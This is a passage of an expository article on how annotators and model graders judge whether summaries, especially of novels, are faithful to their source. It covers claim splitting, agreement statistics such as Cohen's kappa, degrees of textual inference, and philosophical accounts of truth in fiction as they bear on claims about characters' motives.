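# Subjective interpretation in grading model outputs against a source text

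## How a model's output is graded against its source

Grading a language model's output against a source text means checking whether the text supports what the model wrote about it. This is often easy. If a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* calls Mr Darcy a poor farmer, anyone who has read the novel can tell that it is wrong. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a harder case from the end of the film *Inception*. The main character tests where he is with a spinning top, which falls over in the real world but keeps spinning inside another person's subconscious. In the last scene he seems to be back in reality and spins the top, but the film ends before the audience sees whether it falls. Suppose a summary says that the top wobbles and is about to fall, so the character has returned to reality. Some viewers will accept this as what the film shows,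 while others will say the film doesn't show it. Both may have watched the scene equally carefully, but a grader who can choose only "supported" or "unsupported" has to side with one of them.

### From output to score

The source is the text that someone checks an output against, and an output is faithful if the source supports everything in it. One sentence of an output can be faithful and the next not, so most researchers now break the output into claims, single statements that a person can judge separately. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies four factuality methods to summaries, and all four begin this way.

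Take a summary of *Inception* with the sentence "At the end the hero spins his top, which is about to fall because he has returned to reality." Split up, it might give three claims:

- The hero of *Inception* spins his top at the end of the film.
- The top is about to fall at the end of the film.
- The hero has returned to reality at the end of the film.

Papers differ in how finely they split an output into claims. Subbiah and colleagues treat each sentence as a claim. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for human graders of long summaries, splits sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly leaves clauses. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits further, into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, because a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported information. A grader can then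 fail the whole sentence, which discards the supported part, or use a label such as "partly supported", which different people will apply differently.

But splitting a sentence into claims can lose part of its meaning. The word "because" in the sentence about the top appears in none of the three claims, so nobody will check whether the film supports the link between the fall and the hero's return. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this kind of loss in *FABLES*, a collection of graded claims from summaries of novels. They had GPT-4 extract the claims and gave it two main instructions: each claim must make sense without the rest of the summary, and it should keep its setting in time, place and cause wherever possible.

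Next an annotator, a person who assigns labels, judges each claim against the source. This requires much more reading for a novel than for a news article, so Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read the book for pleasure. The researchers chose books from 2023 and 2024 so that the books were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The annotators worked with the full text open. They had to explain their labels and, where they could, quote passages as evidence.

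The annotator then picks a label. The simplest set has two, supported and unsupported, though instructions differ on what counts as support. Min and colleagues add "irrelevant", for statements unrelated to the request. Kim and colleagues offer four labels: faithful, unfaithful, partial support and can't verify. A viewer who thinks the film leaves the top's fate open might well choose "can't verify", which a two-label scheme would not allow.

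When several annotators label the same claim, someone has to combine their answers. Krishna and colleagues collected three judgements for every unit. With three annotators, an obvious rule is to keep the label that at least two of them chose, but the score then doesn't show whether the third disagreed. Kim and colleagues paid one reader per book, so most of their labels rest on a single judgement.

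The last step is arithmetic. The score of an output is

faithfulness score = (number of claims the source supports) ÷ (number of claims in the output)

and the score of a model is the average over its outputs. A summary with 18 supported claims out of 20 gets 90%. Every claim weighs the same in this formula, whether it concerns the colour of a coat or the identity of the murderer. Min and colleagues state equal weight openly as an assumption.

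Some benchmarks use a stricter rule, under which one unsupported claim fails the whole output. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) describes this as taking the minimum of the labels instead of the mean. If two of a summary's three sentences are supported, the mean is 0.67 and the minimum is 0. Under the strict rule, a single disputed remark about a character's feelings can decide whether a page of otherwise plain summary passes.

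Neither rule rewards a model for saying enough. A vague output contains few claims, so all of them can easily be correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of factuality tests from Google, gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company faced challenges. The financial report fully supports that answer. The grading procedure therefore separately checks whether a response meets the request, and counts it as inaccurate if it does not.

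Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a model grader instead, a language model or trained classifier that follows the same steps as a human annotator. In *MaxIM* (2026), for example, a small model splits a passage into standalone claims, replacing pronouns with names, and a larger model checks whether the source entails each claim.

### Faithful is not the same as true

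A claim can be true and still have no support in the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, illustrate this with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked as their candidate for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election. One model's summary added it, 2016, and the year was right. By the standard of faithfulness the model invented a detail; by the standard of factual truth it made no mistake there. (The same summary also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which fails on both counts.)

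Maynez and colleagues call an addition like "2016" an extrinsic hallucination because it brings in material from outside the source. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. For example, another summary of the same article described Sadiq Khan, Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, as a former mayor of London. The article mentions both Khan and the office, but does not say that he had held it.

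Whether a true addition is a problem depends on what the summary is for. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve a summary, as long as they agree with the document and with background knowledge. Someone who wants to know what a contract says will probably be less willing to accept them. Min and colleagues score claims by whether a given body of text supports them, not by whether they are true in some global sense.

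The two standards are easy to confuse because "hallucination" has been used for failures of both. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first referred to content without a basis in the input and later came to cover factual error in general. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for separating the two, using "hallucination" for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data and "factuality" for correctness against established knowledge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) states them as separate rules. The faithfulness rule counts any claim without support in the reference text against the output, while the factual rule counts only contradictions and false claims, so the year 2016 is an error only under the faithfulness rule.

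Factual claims about fiction often can't be checked against anything outside the work. No record outside *Inception* shows where the top came to rest. The exceptions are mostly claims about the book as an object. One summary that Kim and colleagues collected said that the novel *Wildfire* was the first in its series. It is the second, but the book doesn't mention this, so the annotator had to know it from elsewhere. Annotators can seldom look up why a character acts or what a story means, so they have to judge from the text.

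### How much annotators agree

A label from one annotator is more useful if a second annotator would choose the same one. The simplest measure of this is percentage agreement, the share of claims on which two annotators give the same label.

Suppose two annotators, A and B, label the same 100 claims. Each of them calls 90 claims faithful and 10 unfaithful, but they don't pick exactly the same ones:

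| | B: faithful | B: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faithful | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: unfaithful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two graders agree that 85 of the 100 claims are faithful and 5 are unfaithful, so their agreement is 90%. Two people who never looked at the source and said "faithful" at random nine times out of ten would agree nearly as often. Both would say "faithful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the claims and "unfaithful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance.

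Cohen's kappa is a statistic that takes this into account. It compares the agreement above chance with the most that was available above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) suggest thinking about disagreement instead, which many people will find easier. The two guessers would have disagreed 18 times, and the annotators disagreed 10 times. That is 56% as often, and 1 minus 0.56 is again 0.44.

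Kappa falls when one label dominates because chance agreement rises, leaving little room for agreement beyond chance. If A and B had agreed on 45 faithful claims and 45 unfaithful ones, with the same 10 disagreements, percentage agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the same effect with eye examinations of dogs. Two examiners gave the same verdict on 53 of 60 left eyes, nearly all of which passed, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, still with 53 matching verdicts, kappa rose to 0.77. Labels become more lopsided as a summariser improves, so a low kappa on a good model's summaries does not by itself mean that the annotators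 did poor work.

In the table, A called 10 claims unfaithful and B agreed about only 5 of them. The 90% figure hides this disagreement on the label that matters most to anyone looking for errors, and kappa should reflect it. But the size of kappa's chance component depends on an assumption. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* divides agreements into those due to chance and those due to knowledge, and points out that researchers observe only the total and have to estimate the chance part. Two careful readers who agree on 85 faithful claims may have known the answer every time, yet Cohen's formula would still set chance agreement at 82%. If guessers are instead assumed to toss a fair coin, another definition that Vanbelle and colleagues discuss, chance agreement is 50% and the same table gives 0.80.

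With three or more annotators, "agreement" can mean that all of them agree, that a majority does, or the average agreement over all pairs. If two viewers accept the claim about the top and a third rejects it, they disagree by the first definition, agree by the second, and agree in one pair out of three by the third. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing which definition each used. Subbiah and colleagues use the strictest, which requires all annotators to agree.

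### One correct label

Developers use faithfulness scores to compare models. The FACTS suite, for example, feeds a public leaderboard that ranks models from several companies, and one of its four parts measures whether long answers are based only on a given document. Other researchers use human labels to test whether a model grader can replace human annotators. They have the grader label claims that people have already labelled, treat the human labels as correct (the "ground truth"), and count how often the grader agrees. Kim and colleagues tested their model graders this way, and Cheng and colleagues chose theirs by comparison with human ratings of 320 responses.

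Both uses assume that every claim has one correct label. If it does, any annotator or model grader that gives a different label has made an error. Agreement statistics can't establish that this assumption is true, because careless annotators and careful ones who interpret an ambiguous scene differently will both produce a low kappa, and the table of labels looks the same in both cases.

Min and colleagues are unusually open about the first assumption behind their score, which is that it is "undebatable" whether the source supports an atomic fact. They picked biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because such texts satisfy this assumption reasonably well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, repeats the assumption. Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid the problem when the test prompts were written, by telling the writers not to ask for analysis of tone or interpretation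 of an author's intent.

These decisions make sense for someone who wants a clean measurement of dates, names and quarterly results, but someone grading summaries of novels can't make them. A summary would be poor if it left out why the characters act as they do and what the book is about, and informed readers are most likely to disagree about those statements. Subbiah and colleagues therefore give up the assumption that every claim has a label everyone could agree on. If they are right to do so, a developer who sees "unfaithful" next to the claim about the spinning top may learn less about the summary than about which viewer graded it.

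## When a text implies something it does not say

The assumption that a claim has one correct label is safest when the claim repeats something the text states outright. But summaries also contain conclusions the summariser has inferred, and a text can support a conclusion in several ways, some much firmer than others.

### Four relations between text and claim

Here is a short invented passage:

> That winter Marta's brother sent her nine letters from Reykjavik. On Sunday their mother rang and asked whether she had read them. "I've had a terrible week," said Marta. An hour later his car stopped outside. She pushed the letters under a cushion and turned off the lamp.

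Each of these claims about the passage stands in a different relation to it:

| Claim | Relation to the passage | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's brother sent her more than one letter. | Logical entailment | It can't be, if the passage is true. |
| Marta has not read the letters. | Conversational implicature | She has read them but doesn't want to tell her mother. |
| Marta hid the letters because she was ashamed of not having read them. | Inference to the most likely explanation | She had some other reason. |
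| The letters came from Iceland. | Inference that needs outside knowledge | Reykjavik would have to be in another country. |

Logical entailment is the strictest of these relations. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) gives the definition from formal logic, in which a text entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible world where the text is true. For example, a text in which the brother sent Marta nine letters entails that he sent her more than one. The definition assumes that words have fixed meanings in all contexts, so it is hard to apply to ordinary prose.

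Conversational implicature is what speakers convey without saying it. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), which starts from the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, treats understanding as working out what the speaker intends. When Marta's mother asks whether she has read the nine letters, Marta answers that it has been a terrible week. To see the point of this answer, her mother has to supply a premise (people don't get round to nine letters in a terrible week) and conclude that Marta hasn't read them. But speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. Marta could have added, "but I read them all on the train." Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, see this as a reason annotators may label implicatures differently.

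Fiction adds a complication, because Marta is hinting to her mother and may be misleading her. "Marta gives her mother the impression that she hasn't read the letters" is therefore a safer claim than "Marta hasn't read the letters". A summariser who shortens the first to the second changes a claim about what Marta implied on the phone into a claim about whether she read the letters.

An inference to the most likely explanation starts with an event and works back to whatever would best explain it. Nobody tells the reader why Marta hid the letters. Shame would explain it, but perhaps she has read all nine, hated them and wants to avoid talking about them, which would also explain her answer to her mother. The strength of such an inference depends on how poor the other explanations are, and two readers may not think of the same ones.

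For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal had 100 annotators answer each question of this kind. In one, Uncle Jock can't believe he is rich, and after a year of good living he is poor again. Annotators had to choose the more likely cause. Forty-eight chose "He went to town and spent on extravagant things", and 52 chose "Jock poorly managed his finances". Both could easily be true, so annotators who chose differently may not have disagreed about Jock.

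The claim about Iceland is as certain as an entailment for anyone who knows where Reykjavik is, but the passage never mentions the country. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) define such cases as claims that follow from the document only with the help of knowledge about the world. They don't count knowledge of language, including how people hint, as outside knowledge. The boundary between the two is blurry, though, because Marta's mother can't take the hint without knowing something about letters and bad weeks.

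### Three standards of support

Graders seldom receive these distinctions. Their instructions usually contain a sentence or two about what counts as support.

Raters for *SQuALITY* (2022), a collection of summaries of science fiction stories, read or reread each story and looked for factual errors in the summaries. An error was any statement that contradicted the story or was not "directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed" by it. Krishna and colleagues adopted this definition for their own graders, for both stories and biomedical articles.

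By this standard, the claim about the number of Marta's letters passes because the text entails it, and the claim that she had not read them probably passes because the text heavily implies it. Whether the claim about shame passes depends on how strong an implication must be to count as heavy. Krishna and colleagues had annotators mark each clause as either faithful or not, so each annotator had to decide where to set that threshold.

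The Attributable to Identified Sources framework, by Rashkin and colleagues, relies on an imaginary person, the "generic hearer", to decide whether a source supports a statement. Ding and colleagues object that real annotators differ in culture and expertise, and that guidelines often don't specify how much common sense or outside knowledge annotators may use. One of their examples is a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who in 1963 became the youngest person to wear a green jacket and collected his sixth in 1986. A model wrote in its summary that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner gets a green jacket, so to them the source fully supports the summary. Other readers will find nothing in the source about six victories. The annotator has to guess whether the generic hearer follows golf. About 9% of the model-written sentences that Ding and colleagues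 examined needed outside knowledge.

A more permissive standard comes from natural language inference, the task of labelling whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, but "entailment" is looser here than in logic. Dagan and colleagues proposed in 2006 that a premise p entails a hypothesis h if "typically, a human reading p would infer that h is most likely ...", given common background knowledge. By this standard, the text entails that the letters came from Iceland, at least if most people know where Reykjavik is. A reader who thinks shame is the likeliest of several explanations might accept that claim as "most likely true" but deny that the passage heavily implies it.

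Researchers argued over this looseness from the start. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, Zaenen and colleagues wanted a definition that limited the use of world knowledge and separated entailment from implicature. Manning, whose view has mostly prevailed in the field, replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people and that its purpose was to model the inferences they make in practice.

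The difference matters when someone grades a summary. Jiang and de Marneffe discuss a premise that gives the share of unused hospital beds as 58 percent for the company Columbia/HCA and 35 percent for nonprofits. The hypothesis repeats the 58 percent figure and adds "said the report". Of 100 annotators, 97 labelled this as entailment, so typical readers clearly accept it. But "said the report" is an error by the SQuALITY definition, because the premise doesn't mention a report. Jiang and de Marneffe also warn that annotators tend to accept small additions, but that a summary containing this one would be inaccurate.

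Even within natural language inference, the standard for entailment can depend on the instructions. In one example, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Many people would call that most likely true, and three of the original five annotators chose entailment. Nie and colleagues told their annotators to choose entailment if the statement was "definitely correct", and 93 out of 100 chose neutral. The wording may have made the difference, or five annotators may have been too few.

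### How often readers draw the same inference

Both explanations are plausible because a label based on five votes can be unreliable. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 premise-hypothesis pairs from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. To screen out careless workers, they set an entry test and mixed in questions that nearly everyone in an earlier round had answered the same way. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These figures overstate the general problem because the study used only pairs with low agreement. The changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets the pairs came from.

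They then collected 100 more labels for each of 200 examples per dataset from a separate group of annotators. The distance between the two groups' label distributions averaged 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. So if half of one group accepts an inference, roughly half of the other group will too. The majority label was less stable. The two groups chose the same one on only 86% of the MNLI examples, because a nearly even split can produce either majority, even with 100 annotators.

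People sometimes agree on an inference that the text does not state. In one MNLI pair, a character sees Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire them. Adrin might only be making a threat, but 94 of 100 annotators labelled the pair as entailment, although the original majority had called it neutral.

Jiang and de Marneffe looked for the causes of disagreement in 450 of Nie and colleagues' MNLI pairs. They sorted the causes into ten categories, including vague words, implicatures and uncertainty about whether two phrases refer to the same person. The most common cause was an inference that is likely but not certain. In the first round of sorting, it was the only cause they identified for 29% of the pairs, compared with 2% for implicature. At least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed on a label for only 13% of the pairs in which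 a likely inference played a part.

In one of their examples, someone says, "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods again. Sixty-three annotators said it follows that Sir James thinks it's absurd, 35 were neutral and two saw a contradiction.

Such a split could arise in at least two ways. Perhaps everyone thinks it about 70% likely that Sir James agrees, but some people consider 70% enough for "entailment" and others don't. They would then disagree only about the task. Or perhaps some readers are sure that he is agreeing with the speaker, while others are sure that he is only nodding to show that he has heard. Jiang and de Marneffe draw a similar distinction between uncertainty about the state of the world and uncertainty about how to interpret the sentence. Better instructions could settle how likely something must be to count as "entailment", but they couldn't settle what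 the nod means. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that sliding scales or written explanations might help separate the two cases.

### Is the disagreement just noise?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had already used a sliding scale to test whether disagreement is more than error. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. The raters moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was, with "definitely not true" at one end, "definitely true" at the other and "consistent with but not necessarily true" in the middle. The researchers removed raters whose answers bore little relation to other people's or who had too few usable answers, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each person's ratings, since some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

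Their argument depends on the shape of the ratings. If a pair has one true answer and people miss it through inattention or bad luck, the ratings should form a single peak, though the peak might be wide for a hard pair. But if 20 people put the slider near 40 and 20 others leave it near 0, the average is about 20, which nobody chose, and a single curve centred there describes neither group.

To test for this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings of each pair. They fitted two models to the remaining ratings, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several, and checked which made the ten unseen ratings more probable. This guards against mistaking chance for a real pattern, because an accidental second peak should not reappear in new ratings.

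A single peak was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the model gave a second peak more than a fifth of the weight. The extra peaks generally helped predict the unseen ratings. The answer to one such pair depended on whether swatting is necessarily forceful. An average would misrepresent the answers to pairs like this, however many people took part.

This is good evidence against random carelessness. It is weaker evidence that both groups of raters had a defensible reading, because many people can make the same mistake. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes such a case. In complement coercion, someone hears "she began the book" and mentally adds "reading" or "writing". Annotators disagreed about inferences from such sentences, although typically only one label was correct. The study attributes their disagreement to difficulty imagining a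 different scenario.

A slider also doesn't entirely remove differences in how certain raters need to be before they count an inference as true. With "not necessarily true" in the middle, a strict rater could leave the slider there for any inference that isn't certain, while a more lenient one could move it to the right for any that is likely. Rescaling corrects for raters who always give high ratings or always use the extremes, but probably not for a difference that appears only on likely inferences.

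Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, took the more direct approach of asking the annotators themselves. Four people gave one or more labels to each of 500 of Nie and colleagues' MNLI pairs and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if no one who had chosen it still approved their own explanation for it.

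Much of the disagreement did come from error. Of the 500 pairs, 188 (37.6%) had at least one label that failed this test. In one pair, the premise was that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators had used all three labels. On a second look, the one who had chosen entailment and the one who had chosen contradiction both withdrew their labels. That left only neutral, because the text gives a lower limit but no upper one.

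But much of the disagreement remained. After the annotators removed their own errors in the second round, the average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, and chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept the labels that most of the other annotators approved, but that rule can remove a minority reading along with the mistakes. It can also keep a label that its own annotator has withdrawn, as in the preprint case, where two of the other three annotators accepted the argument for contradiction.

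All these pairs came from a set with low agreement, so 37.6% is not an error rate for annotation in general. An annotator may also have withdrawn a label after finding someone else's explanation more convincing, so a withdrawal doesn't prove that the label was a slip.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data with a statistical model that separates the effects of the sentence pair, the annotator and the occasion. When they counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, the pair mattered more than the annotator or the occasion, and the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs. When they instead counted only the labels that annotators later rejected themselves, the annotator mattered far more than the pair, and the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs.

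On ambiguous pairs, annotators disagreed with the consensus much more often but did not retract their labels more often. We would expect this if they had read the sentences differently, but not if they had been careless. The result is somewhat circular, however, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous pairs from patterns in the same annotations.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. They gave raters two single words, two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They acknowledge that some of the increase may be due to fatigue, because paragraphs take more effort to read. But fatigue should not produce separate peaks in the ratings, and the evidence for separate peaks was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs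 than with single words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people rely on shared default meanings when they see only a word, and that context gives them more material for inferences of their own.

Using images instead of text doesn't seem to reduce disagreement either. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared judgements about textual premises with judgements about images, using 225 items and 21 annotators, and found about the same overall level of disagreement. None of these studies gave people an entire novel, which might settle many questions that a paragraph leaves open but also raise new ones.

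### One reply with two opposite meanings

In most of these examples, people disagree about whether an inference goes too far. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which one remark supports two opposite inferences. The benchmark tests language models with 236 questions by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, who also wrote an ideal answer to each of their questions. In this case, one speaker says that there is a lot to tell and that it will take a ton of backstory. The other replies, "Drop the lore man." The model has to say what the reply implies.

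The reply could mean "go on, tell me everything", because in current slang people drop a story the way a musician drops an album. It could also mean "leave out the backstory". The reply entails neither reading. Each is an ordinary implicature that the listener reaches by asking what the speaker intends, and the ideal answer calls the two intentions "functionally opposed".

Suppose a summary says the second speaker wants to hear the backstory. A grader who knows the slang may consider this heavily implied, while another may think it contradicts the text. Asking them how confident they are would not help much, since both may be certain. The typical-reader standard doesn't support the claim if readers split evenly, because then neither meaning is "most likely".

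Foster and colleagues give full credit only to answers that explain both readings. This is a sensible rule for a question about ambiguity, and even the best models they tested had trouble with ambiguity in general. But the ideal answer is one expert's judgement, so it can't show how readers would divide between the two readings. The question also ends at the reply. In a story, the first speaker's next line would probably show how that speaker had taken the reply, though not necessarily how the other had meant it.

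## Claims about why a character acts or what a character feels

A summary of the scene with Marta would probably say why she hid her brother's letters, because without a reason there isn't much of a story. Statements like this are motive claims: they say why a character acts, or what the character feels, wants or believes. A short argument suggests that such claims can't have a correct label at all:

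1. A story reports what its characters do and say.
2. Readers have to infer the motives behind this behaviour.
3. Several motives usually fit the same behaviour.
4. Fictional characters have no lives outside the story, so there are no further facts to show which motive was the real one.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If a real woman hid some letters, there would be a fact about why she did it. Her brother might never learn it, but she could admit it to him years later. Marta is invented and exists only in five sentences. If one annotator accepts the claim that she was ashamed and another rejects it, it is hard to see what would make either of them wrong.

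None of the four premises holds without exceptions, though.

### What the text can settle

Novelists often report what characters think and feel, as well as what they do and say. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the narrator relates Mr Woodhouse's worries about a journey almost in his own words: "He was afraid they should have a very bad drive." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) quotes this line as an example of free indirect discourse, in which a third-person narrator presents events as a character sees them. A summary that says Mr Woodhouse is worried about the drive restates the text, so an annotator doesn't have to infer his feelings.

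This only works if readers can trust the narrator. The encyclopedia's example of an unreliable narrator is Charles Kinbote in Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire*. When a narrator like Kinbote explains his own conduct, the motive is in the text, but readers, like Marta's mother on the phone, still have to decide whether to believe it.

The third premise is most convincing for a single action viewed alone. A whole story can rule out motives that one scene leaves open. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI models can infer motives from illustrated stories, gives the example of Debbie, who sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for a phone. At this point the answer key gives her motive as curiosity. Two pictures later the screen shows a family photograph, and the answer changes to a wish to feel close to the people she misses. A summary that still attributed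 her behaviour to curiosity would have missed something in the story.

Readers in FABLES, a collection of graded claims from book summaries, rejected several claims about motive because they gave the wrong cause. One summary said that the discovery of a love story made a character called Jade curious about a house. The reader replied that a dream had made her curious. Another summary said that a woman's abusive ex-boyfriend became a murder suspect because the murders were so meticulous. The reader said he became a suspect because he had abused her. If the readers remembered their books correctly, these claims are factual errors, just as a wrong date would be.

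But ruling out bad explanations can leave more than one good one. Marta's five sentences make it hard to believe that she hid the letters so her brother would notice them, but she could still have hidden them out of shame or because she disliked them.

### Rules for what a story leaves out

Philosophers have studied the more general problem of how to decide what is true in a story beyond what its text states. Arthur Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, but Holmes surely has one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the stories leave it indeterminate whether his liver is of average size.

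*Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) proposed a rule for what is true in a story. A statement is true in the story if it is true in the possible worlds that differ least from a standard of comparison, counting only worlds where someone tells the story as known fact instead of as fiction. Lewis offered two standards, the actual world and the world as the author's community believed it to be. People have livers by both standards, so Sherlock Holmes has one too, but neither standard determines its size.

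Each standard also has awkward results. In one Holmes story, a snake kills someone after climbing down a bell-rope. Many readers think Doyle had a Russell's viper in mind, and that species can't climb ropes. If the actual world is the standard, Holmes got the solution wrong, though in the story he is plainly right. Using the community's beliefs avoids this problem, since Doyle's readers accepted the climbing snake. But as the philosopher Kendall Walton pointed out, it would also mean that God exists in every Victorian novel that takes no position on the matter, because Victorian England was openly theistic. In many older works it would also be true that women are inferior to men. If a heroine refuses a proposal without giving a reason, her motive might then depend on the prejudices of her first readers.

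The two standards give opposite answers about some motives. Some critics have attributed Hamlet's delay in killing his uncle to an Oedipus complex. *Fictional Truth*, a philosophical paper on Lewis's proposal, notes that the actual-world standard permits psychoanalytic explanations of characters if psychoanalysis is true, and adds that some people won't see this as an objection. The community standard rules out such an explanation for Hamlet, because nobody in Shakespeare's audience had heard of psychoanalysis. An annotator labelling "Hamlet delays because of an Oedipus complex" would need to know which standard to use, and also whether psychoanalysis is true.

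Lewis didn't choose between the standards. He thought each captured how some people talk about fiction, as García-Carpintero explains in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*. He even allowed for people who object to reading anything into a story that isn't explicitly there. For them, a statement is true in the story only if it is true in every world where someone tells the story as known fact. This standard is close to logical entailment, and very few claims about motives would meet it. García-Carpintero, who defends Lewis, thinks it leaves fictional worlds too sparse.

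In some of the worlds where Marta's story is known fact, she hides the letters out of shame, and in others she hides them because she has read all nine and hated them. If neither kind of world is closer to the standard, then neither motive is true in the story, just as no particular size is true of Holmes's liver in his stories.

A claim about a character's motive can have a correct label even when there is no fact about the motive. If the story leaves Marta's motive open, a summary that says she was ashamed goes further than the story does, so "unsupported" is the correct label. "Marta may have been ashamed" would be supported.

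Careful readers can also disagree about whether the story leaves the motive open. Under Lewis's rule, the answer depends on which worlds differ less "on balance", but the rule gives no way to measure this. Someone who finds Marta's shame obvious will think that a world where she is ashamed is closer. Walton's own theory doesn't remove the difficulty. He treats a novel as a prop in a game of make-believe, like a tree stump that children have agreed is a bear, and the text determines what readers are supposed to imagine. Readers who disagreed about Marta's shame will probably also disagree about whether the passage requires them to imagine it.

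The argument therefore holds for fewer claims than it first seemed to. It holds only where the text neither states the motive nor rules it out, and informed readers disagree about how strongly the text suggests it. We can't learn from philosophy how common these claims are in actual summaries.

### What readers rejected in FABLES

FABLES gives a partial answer. Kim and colleagues recruited 14 native English speakers through a freelancing site and bought 26 books that they had already read, all but one of them fiction. Five language models summarised each book, and the summaries yielded 3,158 claims. A single reader judged all five summaries of each book, which took about 11 hours and paid $200 per book. Readers labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partial support or can't verify.

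The readers accepted most of the claims and called 247 of them unfaithful. Kim and colleagues left out 42 of these because the reader's explanation was unclear, and sorted the other 205 by subject:

| What the claim was about | Share of unfaithful claims | How often the rejection was subjective |
|---|---|---|
| State of a character, relationship or place | 38.6% | 5.5% |
| Event | 31.5% | 3.0% |
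| Cause or effect, including goals and motives | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| The narrative as a whole, including themes | 11.2% | 16.7% |
| Introspection: thoughts, feelings and opinions | 7.5% | 7.7% |

Kim and colleagues also sorted the claims by the reasoning needed to reject them. Half (50.2%) needed indirect reasoning, meaning more than one step from the text, and 36.8% needed only one step. Another 5.7% needed information from outside the story. Only 7.2% depended on the reader's subjective judgement.

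The table has no separate row for claims about motive. "She was afraid" belongs under introspection, and "she left because she was afraid" belongs under cause or effect, but a claim that a character is under pressure from his father was counted as a state. The last column is also based on small numbers, and the 7.7% in the introspection row is two cases out of 26.

The 7.2% is not a measure of how often readers disagree about interpretation, because the analysis includes only claims that a reader rejected. If a summary gives a debatable motive and the reader shares that interpretation, the reader labels the claim "faithful" and the analysis leaves it out. The researchers also decided which claims were subjective from one reader's explanation, without consulting a second reader. One summary said that Justine feels guilty about Amy's death, and the reader explained only that Justine doesn't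 feel guilty. This explanation doesn't show whether the novel rules out guilt or whether another reader would have found it there.

Two of the rejected claims show how much a verdict can depend on the reader. Kim and colleagues use the first as their example of a subjective rejection. It comes from a summary of *Divine Rivals*, a fantasy novel about a war between two gods. Forest goes to war and ends up fighting for the enemy god, but later rescues his sister Iris and takes her home. The summary said he was "torn between his desire to protect Iris and confronting his past actions". The reader called this unfaithful, saying that Forest makes no real effort to confront his past and that his main motivation is to protect Iris.

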